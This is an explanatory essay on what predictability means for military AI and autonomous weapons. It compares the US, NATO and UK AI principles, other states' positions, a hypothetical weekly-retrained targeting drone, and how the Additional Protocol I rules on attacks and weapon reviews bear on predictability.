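# Predictability in Military AI Doctrine: Requirement or Tradeoff?

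## What does predictability mean for a military AI system?

The predictability of a military artificial intelligence (AI) system is how well the people responsible for it can foresee what it will do, and with what effects, in given conditions. Armed forces use AI for logistics, maintenance, surveillance and advice on targets, and increasingly in weapons. Predictability comes up in the principles that defence ministries have published for such systems since about 2020, and in diplomats' arguments in Geneva over rules for autonomous weapons.

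Predictability matters most for autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. A commander who activates one has to judge beforehand what it will do, and international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, governs how that commander may use force. Yet defence ministries also want systems that can cope with an enemy who changes tactics, and a system that changes its behaviour seems harder to predict. Officials, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether every such system must be predictable or whether a ministry may give up some predictability for military advantage. They also use the word in different senses, which makes the disagreement hard to follow.

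### Why trained models surprise people

Much of current military AI relies on trained models. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Engineers collect examples, such as photographs labeled "tank" or "truck", and run a procedure that gradually adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the labels. They do not write the model's rules by hand. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson write in *Practical guidance* that a good model replicates the relationship between inputs and outputs in its training set and satisfies the safety requirements.

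Training data give little basis for predicting how a model will handle inputs unlike them. If every photograph of a truck came from a desert in summer, the model will still produce an answer for a truck under snow, but nobody has checked what that answer will be. Engineers call this difference between training and deployment data dataset shift. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022) describes it as common.

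Cross-validation, the usual test, is not enough to show that a military AI system is predictable. Engineers train the model on part of their data and measure its accuracy on the rest. Both parts come from the same collection, so a good score shows only how the model handles similar data. Australia's defence science agency, DST Group, made this point in the title of its 2019 paper, *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*.

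The clearest evidence comes from medicine. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021) describes versions of an eye-image model that differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts the training procedure. On images from a new type of camera, the versions diverged more than anyone would have expected from the standard tests. A model for skin conditions showed similar variation among patients with different skin types, although its overall performance stayed stable from seed to seed.

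A trained network can be unpredictable in practice even if it always gives the same output for the same input, because nobody can test every input. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds that a small change in the input can produce a very large change in the output, so a test on one image is weak evidence of how the network will handle another, even if the two look nearly identical to the human eye.

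### Predictability and understandability

In September 2020, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study of predictability in military AI by Arthur Holland Michel. States had by then been discussing autonomous weapons for years, but UNIDIR's announcement of the study, *Mystery Machines* (2020), noted "significant ambiguity" about what it meant for a system to be predictable or understandable.

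UNIDIR (2023) describes a common expectation that "AI should do what we expect it to do", and for intelligible reasons. Predictability concerns whether a system does what people expect, while understandability concerns how far people can grasp how and why it behaves as it does. Either can occur without the other. For example, a pilot may learn that a targeting aid fails at dusk without knowing why. Even an engineer who knows every rule in a drone swarm's software may not foresee the pattern that forms when fifty of the drones react to one another.

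Holland Michel also distinguished technical from operational predictability. A system is technically predictable if it performs a task as well as it did in testing. It is operationally predictable if the people who deploy it can anticipate its actions and their effects on a real mission. For example, an uncrewed boat that searches for mines might find 98 out of 100 in trials, avoid every obstacle, and then do exactly as well in a real harbour. Its crew still could not say which way it would turn or how close it would pass to a ferry, because they would not know where the mines, nets and fishing boats were. Some of this uncertainty is inherent in the task, since the crew would have less need of the boat if they already knew what was in the harbour.

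A system can surprise its users without malfunctioning. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, base their account on this point. They define predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do, and the problem covers both correct and incorrect outcomes. They argue that even a system without design errors may produce outcomes that are formally correct but unwanted and impossible to foresee at deployment. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) applies the same idea to large language models that advise commanders, but accepts that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem.

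### Predictability and reliability

Reliability is how consistently a system does what its makers designed it to do, in the conditions they designed it for. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, Wallach (2016) told diplomats that engineers have traditionally judged weapons by reliability and similar terms. Doyle and colleagues, whose work Canada's defence ministry helped to fund, define reliability as the extent to which a system does or does not fail, and note that failure can itself be predictable. Both reliable and unreliable systems can therefore be either predictable or unpredictable.

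| | Predictable | Hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable** | A supply drone flies its programmed route on nearly every trip, and its crew knows the route. | A search drone finds its target vehicle on nearly every trip but chooses a route that its crew cannot foresee. |
| **Less reliable** | A munition has a known dud rate of 5%. | An image classifier in a new theatre of war often mistakes one vehicle for another, and nobody can say when. |

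If the munition's failures are independent of one another, each round has a 5 percent chance of failing, and nobody can say more than that about whether a particular round will explode. Of 1,000 rounds, though, about 50 will fail, and the number will be between 37 and 63 roughly 95 percent of the time. A commander can plan around that range, and so can the people who later clear the ground. The failure rate was measured under test conditions, however, and soft ground or long storage may raise it.

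AI systems rarely come with such a figure for the conditions of war. Mechanical systems typically fail in repeatable ways, while AI failures can depend on context, according to *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025). When UNIDIR released his later report *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel went further and called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". That is too sweeping, because some AI failures follow a pattern that users can learn, and testers can measure whether a system's failures do.

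*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) shows that systems with the same average performance can differ in predictability. It describes six hypothetical self-driving cars, each with an average performance of 62.5%. Car A does badly on winding roads and car B in fog. Predicting how cars C and D will perform requires knowing both the road and the weather, and cars E and F show no simple pattern. The owner of car A can therefore check a map and decline a trip on winding roads, but the owner of car F has no such way to judge a trip in advance.

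The paper then defines unpredictability as the smallest average error that a forecaster can achieve when forecasting how well the system will do. One way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability of success and the result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

unpredictability = the minimum, over the available forecasters, of the average of (forecast − result)²

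Suppose every journey either succeeds or fails. With no visible pattern, the best forecast is 62.5% each time, and the average squared error is 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.23. If the windingness of the road perfectly predicts which journeys succeed, the error falls to zero. The error is also zero for a car that crashes every time, which is why no ministry wants predictability by itself.

Sources use the term "predictability" differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats it as one of four dimensions of reliability, along with consistency, robustness (how well a system maintains its performance when conditions change) and safety. It defines predictability as whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail. A ministry that demands "reliability" in this broad sense also demands some predictability, which the narrower engineering sense of reliability does not include.

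### Traceability and explainability

Traceability is how far investigators can record and reconstruct a system's data, design and outputs afterwards. Explainability is how far its makers can give people understandable reasons for an output. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, follows the US standards institute NIST in using "explainability" more narrowly, for an account of the mechanism inside an algorithm, which an engineer needs. It uses "interpretability" for the meaning of the output to its user, which is mostly what a junior operator in the field needs.

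One way to explain a complex model is to build a simpler one, such as a short decision tree, that imitates its outputs. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) points out that the simpler model only approximates what happens inside the original. It may give a plausible reason for a past output and still mislead about future ones.

Even a complete record of every image that a targeting model has received and every label it has given covers only the situations that have occurred, and many different models could have produced it. Two versions of a model that differ only in their random seed might leave identical logs for a year, then behave differently when the force fits a new camera. Investigators can use the log to establish what went wrong, but explaining a failure is different from anticipating it, a distinction that *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates with a delivery robot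 that loses a parcel. Logs still help with prediction, because forecasters need past successes and failures to learn from, but a ministry that has secured traceability still has to do the forecasting.

### Three kinds of adaptation

An adaptive system changes its behaviour in response to new situations or data. It can do so in three ways, which pose very different problems for predictability.

A frozen model can still respond to a new situation, because its output varies with its input even though its parameters cannot change while it is in use. A drone with a frozen model can steer around a jammer that appears in its path. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) observes that unpredictability is intrinsic to frozen systems too, especially when the training data represent the problem poorly. The paper also mentions recurrent models, whose output depends on an internal state as well as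 on the current input. Similarly, a language model that keeps notes during a long task may answer the same question differently in the first hour and the tenth, even though its parameters stay fixed.

*Engineers retrain the model between missions.* They add data from recent operations, such as images of a new kind of decoy, and produce new parameters. Doyle and colleagues described this in 2022 as the standard response to novelty. Retraining between missions leaves time to test the new version and to approve or reject it. Those tests have to establish how much of the evidence about the old version still holds for the new one.

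*The model learns in use.* Its parameters change during a mission without a new approval. Within hours, the force may be operating a model that no one has tested, and two units that were identical when built may differ because they met different enemies. Doyle and colleagues noted that most of what the literature called adaptability was anomaly detection, and that few models adapted in real time. Critics of "adaptive weapons" often object to this kind of learning, while defenders are often thinking of a model with fixed parameters that copes well with surprises.

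### To whom, of what, over what conditions?

A bare statement that a system is predictable tells a commander very little. Three questions make it testable.

Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, stress that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable, and that it depends partly on people's capacity to understand the system. A developer with two years of test data may foresee behaviour that a lieutenant with two days of training cannot. The formal definition also depends on the forecaster, because its result varies with which forecasters are available and what resources they have. The forecaster may be a person, a separate program that has learned from past results, or the system itself, if it reports its own confidence. A confidence report helps only if it is accurate and reaches someone responsible in time to act. It need not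 reach the enemy, so a system can be predictable in this sense to its own side but unpredictable to the enemy.

Predictability can apply to a system's individual actions, their effects or its failure rate. The crew of an air-defence gun may be sure that it will fire at a fast incoming object, have no idea where the debris will land, and know from trials that it misidentifies one object in 200. For many purposes outcomes matter more than the steps that lead to them, so *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* aims to forecast performance and safety without forecasting every step. With weapons this can leave a gap, because a crew that knows the error rate still can't tell which object the gun will misidentify, and that object may be an airliner.

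A system may be predictable only under certain conditions. Its operating envelope is the set of conditions and effects for which the responsible authorities have tested and approved it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines a similar concept mathematically. Its "validity envelope" is the largest set of cases in which expected performance stays above one chosen threshold and the forecasting error stays below another. For a self-driving car, that might be all roads with less than a certain amount of winding. Engineers can enforce some limits automatically. In run-time assurance, a simple, verified monitor takes over from a complex controller when the system nears a set limit, such as the edge of a permitted area.

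Answering all three questions turns a vague claim into one that a tester can try to refute. For example, the claim might be that the ship's captain can foresee, to within one percentage point, how often the system will mistake a fishing boat for a patrol boat in daylight, in moderate seas and with the current radar.

### Requirements, tradeoffs and the force of rules

If predictability is a requirement, no one may use a system that falls short of it, even one that would win the battle. Decision-makers who treat it as a tradeoff may accept less predictability in return for enough of another quality, such as mission success, but they have to decide how much is enough. CSET accepts that engineers will trade characteristics against one another when they write specifications, and asks only that they first understand and assess each one separately. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* combines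 elements of both views. It argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance, but it also looks for the systems that offer the best balance of the two.

A rule's force also depends on whether it appears in doctrine, policy or law. Doctrine is an armed force's guidance on how to fight, and it leaves officers room for judgement. Policy, which includes most published AI principles, directs a ministry's own staff, and the ministry can rewrite it or grant exceptions. Law, including IHL, binds the state itself. A state that breaks it answers to other states, and individuals may face prosecution for the gravest violations. Legal review connects IHL to procurement because the state checks, before fielding a weapon, that its forces can use it lawfully.

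New law on autonomous weapons might come from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that discusses them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A text from the group is not binding as a treaty would be unless states make it one. Marijan finds that most states are reluctant to support strong binding instruments on military AI, and that militaries are more willing to accept voluntary measures.

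How strict a rule is does not determine whether it is legally binding. A ministry can make predictability an absolute requirement in its policy and waive it a month later. Binding law can also require weighing harms against benefits. For example, the proportionality rule in international humanitarian law prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

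## What do the US, UK, NATO and other states' principles demand?

The AI principles of the US Department of Defense (2020), NATO (2021) and the UK Ministry of Defence (2022) all call for things close to predictability, such as defined uses, testing and staff who understand the system, but none of them uses the word "predictable". Whether they demand predictability depends on small differences in wording, which are easy to miss because the lists look so alike.

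### The US principles of 2020

On 24 February 2020, the Pentagon adopted five principles for its use of AI in combat and elsewhere (Associated Press, *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, 2020). Its AI was to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The official announcement, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, describes each principle in a sentence or two.

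Under the "reliable" principle, AI capabilities "will have explicit, well-defined uses", and their "safety, security, and effectiveness" will be subject to testing and assurance within those uses for as long as they are in service. The principle does not set a pass mark. If testers find that a target recogniser gets one vehicle in ten wrong, they have done the required testing, but someone else has to decide whether that error rate is acceptable. "Assurance" implies that the evidence must justify confidence in the system, but the department did not specify how much confidence.

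The "traceable" principle requires auditable methods, data sources and documentation. It also requires that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology, how engineers developed it and how it operates. That understanding will probably help an officer predict the system's behavior, but the principle doesn't require anyone to show that the officer can predict what the system will do on a particular mission.

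Under its "governable" principle, which deals with surprises, the US Department of Defense undertook to build systems that can "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and to be able to disengage or deactivate those that show "unintended behavior". But unintended behaviour can be predictable, as with a munition's known dud rate, and a surprising action may be what the designers intended. A shutdown also helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, which is more likely with a slow surveillance drone than with a missile two seconds from impact.

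### What the Defense Innovation Board recommended

The principles began as a proposal from the Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advises the secretary of defense. The board worked on them for 15 months, consulted more than 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comments. Its *AI Principles*, published in October 2019, used "should". The Department of Defense changed this to the stronger "will", but it also changed some of the nouns.

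The Defense Innovation Board had asked for a well-defined "domain of use", but the department promised well-defined "uses". A use can be just a task, such as finding armoured vehicles. A domain more naturally includes the terrain, the weather and perhaps the enemy's habits, so it is closer to an operating envelope. The department also replaced the proposal's tests of "robustness" with tests of "effectiveness". This removed the only word in the principle that pointed to changed conditions, since a recogniser can be effective on the day of the test and useless in fog. The announcement gives no reason for either edit, and they may reflect wording preferences more than policy. Another edit helped predictability. The proposal required only "technical experts" to understand the system, but the department changed this to "relevant personnel", which can include the commander who sends it out.

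A supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* explains the reasons for each principle and describes the limits of testing in 2019. It calls traditional methods "insufficient" for some machine-learning systems, including those that keep learning, partly because their domain of use can be very hard to define. Engineers would have to verify such systems while they were running, which might have "substantial policy implications" for weapons that need legal review. Frozen models, which no longer learn, also needed new methods, although some verification was possible. Where several AI systems interact, there might be too many possible situations to test adequately.

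The Defense Innovation Board called for research and for a level of assurance that depends on the mission. Missions that put no one's life, well-being or property at risk might need none, while those with lives at stake would need more. The Board did not go as far as a promise to test and assure every system, which, taken literally, would keep the department from fielding any system that nobody knows how to test.

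Nobody can trace all the data that a continuously learning model takes in. For traceability, the supporting document therefore suggests automatically testing the system with hypothetical cases throughout its life, to check for bias, brittleness and shifts away from the training data. The answers would build up a record of how the system behaves. That record could help with prediction, because a force could use it to notice changes in the system's answers before they matter in the field.

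On governability, the Defense Innovation Board expected AI systems to fail, sometimes "in surprising ways". It wanted designers to list possible failures, and it wanted high-risk systems to detect when they had left their intended domain, then either ask a human operator or stop. The board was recommending what *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* calls predictability, under another name. It was more cautious about off switches. The Department of Defense already uses weapons that no one can call back after a certain point, and the board warned in a footnote that holding AI to a higher standard could constrain the department.

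The supporting document comes closest to requiring predictability in its discussion of responsibility. It says a commander can answer for an AI system only with enough information about its behaviour, and compares this to informed consent. It adds that the department should not use a system if deploying it to its full extent may lead to unintended harmful outcomes. But it also allows that "some principles may override others", depending on context. A principle that can be overridden is not strictly a requirement, and the committee offered no rule for deciding which principle should take precedence.

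### NATO's version

In its 2021 AI strategy, NATO adopted six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Much of the text follows the American principles. AI applications "will have explicit, well-defined use cases" and will be tested and assured within those use cases throughout their life cycle. Members must be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

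NATO's reliability principle, however, covers "safety, security, and robustness", the combination that the US department had dropped. NATO also mentioned certification through "established NATO and/or national certification procedures", which at least implies that someone can refuse approval, though "and/or" leaves members to decide who. Under the explainability and traceability principle, applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", but NATO did not specify to whom. The US text at least refers to relevant personnel.

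In the sentence that introduces the list of principles, Allies and NATO "commit to ensuring" that applications follow them, including those they merely "consider for deployment". This is a political promise among governments. NATO describes the principles as a baseline and notes that some members already had their own. The principles also support interoperability. For example, the crew of a Dutch battery that receives target data from a Polish drone has reason to care what the people who approved the drone meant by "reliable".

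NATO's revised strategy of July 2024 listed the six principles by name without changing their wording. Its new work focused on checking whether applications follow them, through a network of test centres, assessment templates, standards, and recommended practices for certification. Test facilities are meant to assess whether members can use an application safely and in line with the principles under varied technical, procedural and operational conditions. This could improve predictability more than rewording the principles would, since a testing requirement has little effect without facilities to carry it out.

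In the 2024 revision, NATO also distinguished narrow AI, built for specific tasks, from multi-purpose models capable of complex tasks, and wanted to use the newer technology "as soon as possible" where applicable. Under its reliability principle, AI applications should still have well-defined use cases. A staff officer can define one for a large language model, such as summarising intercepted radio traffic, but the model will also answer questions about where to aim, and the revised text does not explain how to keep users within the use case.

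### The UK: "perform as expected"

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) uses the strongest wording, setting out what people or systems "must" do or be under each of its five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. It also comes closest to naming predictability. Its list of the main challenges of defence AI includes "unpredictability", the risk that systems behave unpredictably in new or complex environments "or as they learn and adapt over time".

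Under the reliability principle, systems "must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure", and the explanation adds that they must "perform as expected, within acceptable performance parameters". This is closer to predictability than anything in the American or NATO principles, because it measures the system against what people expect of it. The

 phrase describes reliability in the narrow engineering sense if "expected" refers to the design team's specification, but predictability if it refers to what the operator foresees. The ministry did not choose between the two, but it did ask that personnel have a suitable understanding of a system's performance and parameters, which makes the operator's expectations relevant.

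The qualifiers soften the "must". In the explanation, "demonstrably reliable" becomes "suitably reliable", and someone in the ministry has to decide which parameters are acceptable. Reviewers must regularly revisit and test those parameters, particularly as systems "learn and evolve over time" or move to new contexts. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore accepted in its principles that a system may change after deployment, on the condition that checks continue. The American principle covers such systems only through its reference to entire life cycles.

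The UK lists "Understanding" as a separate principle. Relevant people must appropriately understand both the system and its outputs, and designers must build in ways for them to do so. Depending on their job, they may need to know how well the system performs, how it can fail and where not to use it. The UK Ministry of Defence concedes that some machine learning is hard to explain fully, so it allows an audit of either the system or its outputs, to a level that satisfies the people formally responsible.

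Under the responsibility principle, no one may deploy a system without clear lines of responsibility. The designated duty holder, the official who answers for the risk, should not accept that responsibility unless satisfied that he or she can exercise control in proportion to the risk, which gives duty holders something like a veto. Unpredictability also appears under harm mitigation, as a possible cause of unintended military harm. That principle requires harms to be assessed and reduced "wherever possible", so a system may remain somewhat unpredictable and still comply.

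In the same document, the UK Ministry of Defence argued against ruling systems out early. It wrote that limits imposed at the outset would risk being arbitrary and soon out of date, and that it might even be unethical not to use AI where it would lead to better outcomes. It also rejected constant human supervision as a general rule, because a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may need defences that fire faster than a person can react. In such cases, people can exercise control by setting the system's operational parameters in advance, but this works only if they can foresee what the system will do within those parameters.

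| Text | "Predictable" | What stands in its place | Verb | Main qualifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Board, 2019 | Absent from the principles | Defined domain of use; tests of safety, security and robustness; shutdown | "should" | "Appropriate understanding", by technical experts |
| U.S. Department of Defense, 2020 | Absent | Defined uses; tests of safety, security and effectiveness; shutdown | "will" | "Appropriate understanding", by relevant personnel |
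| NATO, 2021 | Absent | Defined use cases; tests of safety, security and robustness; certification; shutdown | "will", after "commit to ensuring" | "Appropriately understandable"; NATO "and/or" national procedures |
| NATO, 2024 | Absent | The same six principles, with more testing and certification | Principles not reworded | None added to the principles |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2022 | Absent, but "unpredictability" is a listed risk | Performance "as expected"; regular tests; knowledge of how the system fails | "must" | "Suitably reliable"; "acceptable performance parameters" |

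The UK uses the strictest verb, "must", but its standard is also the most openly adjustable, because officials can decide case by case what is acceptable.

### Other states and the Political Declaration

The United States reused much of its 2020 wording in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in February 2023. The declaration is not legally binding. It covers decision support and payroll systems as well as weapons, according to a US military news story posted by the 315th Airlift Wing. Under the declaration, endorsing states should give military AI explicit, well-defined uses, test it rigorously within those uses, and be able to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour.

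The declaration adds a sentence on adaptation that the 2020 principles lack. It says that for systems that teach themselves or update continuously, states should make sure, for instance by monitoring, that critical safety features have not degraded. The rest of the system's behaviour may change. For example, a drone may learn new search patterns as long as it still stays inside its permitted area. The declaration says only that states "should" do this, and it does not define which safety features are critical.

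France, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea endorsed the declaration, but India did not. France and Canada also share NATO's baseline. The national texts differ considerably in status. Australia's defence science agency published a method for ethical AI in 2021, built around responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability, but it is a technical report, not government policy. India's armed forces received a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in 2024 that puts reliability and robustness first among its five principles. In 2025, Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines for research on equipment that uses AI. They sort projects by risk and exclude lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. South Korea hosted the 2024 summit that produced the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding text under which personnel should be able to understand, explain, trace and trust the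 outputs of military AI.

In 2021, France's Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, recommended that the country renounce lethal weapons able to change their own operating rules beyond a set framework of use. It accepted partially autonomous weapons that stay within the framework. The test is whether a weapon can exceed the limits people have set for it, so one that stays within them could pass even if its behaviour sometimes surprises its crew.

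China has gone furthest towards judging autonomous weapons by whether they stay within human expectations. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks on these weapons, it proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" ones, which it identified by five characteristics. Such a weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention for its whole task, cannot be terminated, and kills indiscriminately. It also evolves, learning on its own as it interacts with its environment and expanding its functions and capabilities beyond what humans expect.

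That last criterion would ban unpredictable learning only in very narrow circumstances. On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five characteristics at once to be banned, so China could field one that learns far beyond its designers' expectations as long as somebody can switch it off. Few armed forces want a weapon that nobody can stop. The criterion also covers only learning during use, so it excludes frozen models. And a state accused of fielding such a weapon could reply that its engineers had expected the new behaviour.

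### Which texts are in force in late 2026?

NATO presents its 2021 and 2024 strategies together as current policy, so its original six principles still apply unchanged. The UK still bases its policy on its five principles of 2022, and JSP 936, a later ministry directive, turns them into procedures.

The American position is less clear. As late as September 2025, *Responsible AI*, a page of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), presented alignment with the 2020 principles as a requirement, stating that the department did not develop or deploy AI "unless" it was aligned with them. Then in January, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, issued a strategy that put speed first and instructed the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it. The strategy neither names nor rescinds the 2020 principles, but they are not statute,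 and it creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

In its strategy, the Department of War listed data sharing, contracting, and test and evaluation among the areas where it wanted to eliminate "blockers". It dealt with responsible AI separately, in a passage about ideological "tuning" and suppliers' restrictions on lawful use, so Defense One (2026) went beyond the text when it counted "responsible AI" among the blockers. Test and evaluation may matter more here than the "responsible AI" label, because the 2020 principle on reliability depends on testing. If the department regards some of its testing rules as obstacles, it can weaken the principle without changing its wording.

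The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) directs national security agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The list includes neither "predictable" nor "traceable". Reliability, in the narrow engineering sense, means performing as required under given conditions. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it. People steer a system mostly before they use it and control it once it is running, but neither requires anyone to forecast what the system will do in between.

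Robustness returns, however, in a more demanding form than in 2019. The White House defines it as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", whereas the 2020 principles promised tests only within defined uses. An agency can't list every condition outside the intended ones, so it can show robustness only to those it anticipates. The definition favors adaptation, because a system that copes with a new kind of jamming is robust even if nobody foresaw how it would cope.

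The memorandum replaced NSM-25, a Biden administration directive on AI and national security that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls "outdated". The memorandum does not mention the 2020 principles either, so they appear to remain formally in force, alongside orders to bring older guidance into line with newer priorities. The Pentagon's web page about the principles is marked as part of a "historical collection", but that label does not repeal them. The memorandum also gave the department 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described that update as pending.

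Congress could write a requirement closer to predictability into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which a Senate committee finished in June. Under the draft, the Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that systems function "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". This resembles the UK's "as expected" but also covers enemies trying to make the system behave differently. The draft would also require records of target selection and a register of failures and near misses. It was not yet law when the association described it in summer 2026.

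### A drone with a new model every week

Suppose an army flies drones that find armoured vehicles and pass their positions to the artillery. The enemy keeps changing its camouflage, so every Sunday engineers retrain the drones' target recogniser on images from the past week, and on Monday the army loads the new version. The recogniser's parameters stay fixed in flight. In week 12, the new version finds 95 of every 100 armoured vehicles, up from 88, but mistakes 5 of every 100 ambulances for armoured vehicles, up from 1.

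Under the US principles of 2020, finding armoured vehicles from the air would count as an explicit use. Testing has to cover the system's entire life cycle, which most naturally means that the week-12 version needs its own test. The text does not settle what should happen after that test, because the new version is more effective at its task but less safe for ambulance crews, and the principle includes no figure the approving officer could use to weigh one against the other. Traceability requires the engineers to document each week's images, labels and methods. Governability requires that the crew be able to shut the recogniser off if it starts marking ambulances, though they can do this only if they notice the error.

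The Defense Innovation Board anticipated this case, warning that pushing new data to models in the field quickly and repeatedly risks "aggregating errors" unless automatic checks validate the data and the resulting model. For example, if someone labels a batch of ambulances as troop carriers in week 9, the mistake can stay in the training set for weeks 10, 11 and 12. A record of the data would help investigators find the mistake, but keeping it out of the drones would require a check before Monday.

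NATO's wording suggests a certifying authority. One ally might require a new certificate for each version, which would rule out weekly retraining if certification takes a month. Another might certify the retraining procedure once, with fixed tests that every version must pass. The principle permits either approach, so two members could treat the same drone differently and both claim to comply. The word "robustness" would at least give certifiers grounds to ask how the new version handles vehicles, weather and camouflage that were missing from last week's images.

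The British officer would start with the acceptable parameters. If the ministry has set a limit of 2 ambulances in 100, the week-12 version fails, and because the wording is "must", its better score on armoured vehicles can't make up for that. The officer can go back to the old version or ask the ministry to review the limit. If the ministry raises it to 5, the same version passes, so the UK wording requires systems to meet the limit but doesn't fix what the limit is. The principle of understanding also creates work, because crews who have learned the old version's weaknesses need to learn the new ones every Monday.

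"Demonstrably reliable" is also harder to satisfy than it looks. Suppose the testers have only 50 images of ambulances and pass any version that gets at most one of them wrong, which matches the limit of 2 in 100. If the errors are independent, a version with a true error rate of 5% will still pass about 28% of the time:

0.95⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴⁹ ≈ 0.28

More images would reduce that chance, but the team has to collect and label them before Monday.

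The Political Declaration's sentence on continuously updating systems fits the drone best, if the ability to tell an ambulance from a tank counts as a critical safety feature. The drone falls outside China's proposed ban because engineers retrain it and the crew can switch it off. If a contractor retrains it for an American force, the White House memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum does not define "materially", so officials would have to decide whether each Sunday night's retraining needs approval.

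## Does the law of war already require predictable weapons?

No rule of international humanitarian law mentions predictability, but some lawyers infer a requirement for it from rules about how armed forces may attack and how states must check new weapons. If they are right, the loose wording of the American, British and NATO principles matters much less, because no ministry can exempt itself from the law. The most detailed versions of those rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

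### What the rules on attacks assume

Article 51 of the protocol prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires. A contagious disease is the textbook example, since it can spread from soldiers to a nearby town whatever the attacker intended. This rule requires attackers to foresee the outer limits of the harm, which they can hardly do if they have no idea what a weapon will do. But a timer or an empty landscape can sometimes set those limits, even if the attacker cannot predict how the weapon will behave within them. For example, if a force releases a munition with twenty minutes of battery over a desert where nobody lives within 100 kilometres, no one can say which way it will turn, but it cannot reach a civilian.

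The proportionality rule comes closer to requiring a forecast, because attackers must weigh the civilian harm that "may be expected" against the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An officer who cannot even roughly estimate the civilian harm cannot weigh it against the advantage. A blog post from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) argues that attackers must also consider indirect and delayed effects, such as a power cut that disrupts a hospital's water supply.

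Lawyers judge such a forecast by what the commander knew when making it. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* (2026) describes proportionality as a test of conduct, not results, based on the commander's reasonable judgement at the time. For war crimes cases, *The conduct of hostilities, attack effects and criminal accountability* treats the results of an attack as evidence that should rarely be decisive. This protects a commander whose sound estimate turned out to be wrong, but it is less clear that it protects one who had no basis for an estimate.

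Article 57, on precautions, requires "constant care" to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. A planner choosing between a guided bomb and an autonomous munition has to compare what each would probably do at the specific location of the attack. The duty also continues after launch. Norway told the GGE in September 2026 that constant care requires reassessment as circumstances change, according to an automatic transcript (UN, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). If nobody can recall the weapon, the forecast before launch has to cover the whole flight.

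Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must conduct a legal review to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The reviewer needs evidence of how the weapon behaves, but only in its intended or expected use. For example, a state need not review an anti-tank mine for use inside a school if no one plans to put it there. The review therefore depends on the weapon being predictable within something like an operating envelope.

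### Which states does the protocol bind?

China, Russia, France, the UK and Ukraine are parties to Additional Protocol I, but the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Turkey and Iran are not. The basic rules on distinction (attacking only military targets), proportionality and precautions also bind the non-parties as customary law, which comes from what states generally do and accept as law. States disagree about some of the details of these rules.

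Article 36 is less clearly binding on states that have not joined the treaty. At the GGE, Turkey objected to wording taken from Article 36 because Turkey had never joined. Ukraine called weapon reviews "an emerging standard of international law" and noted that some non-parties have effective review procedures while some parties have none. The United States, for example, is not a party but reviews new weapons, according to another article in *JUSTICE*.

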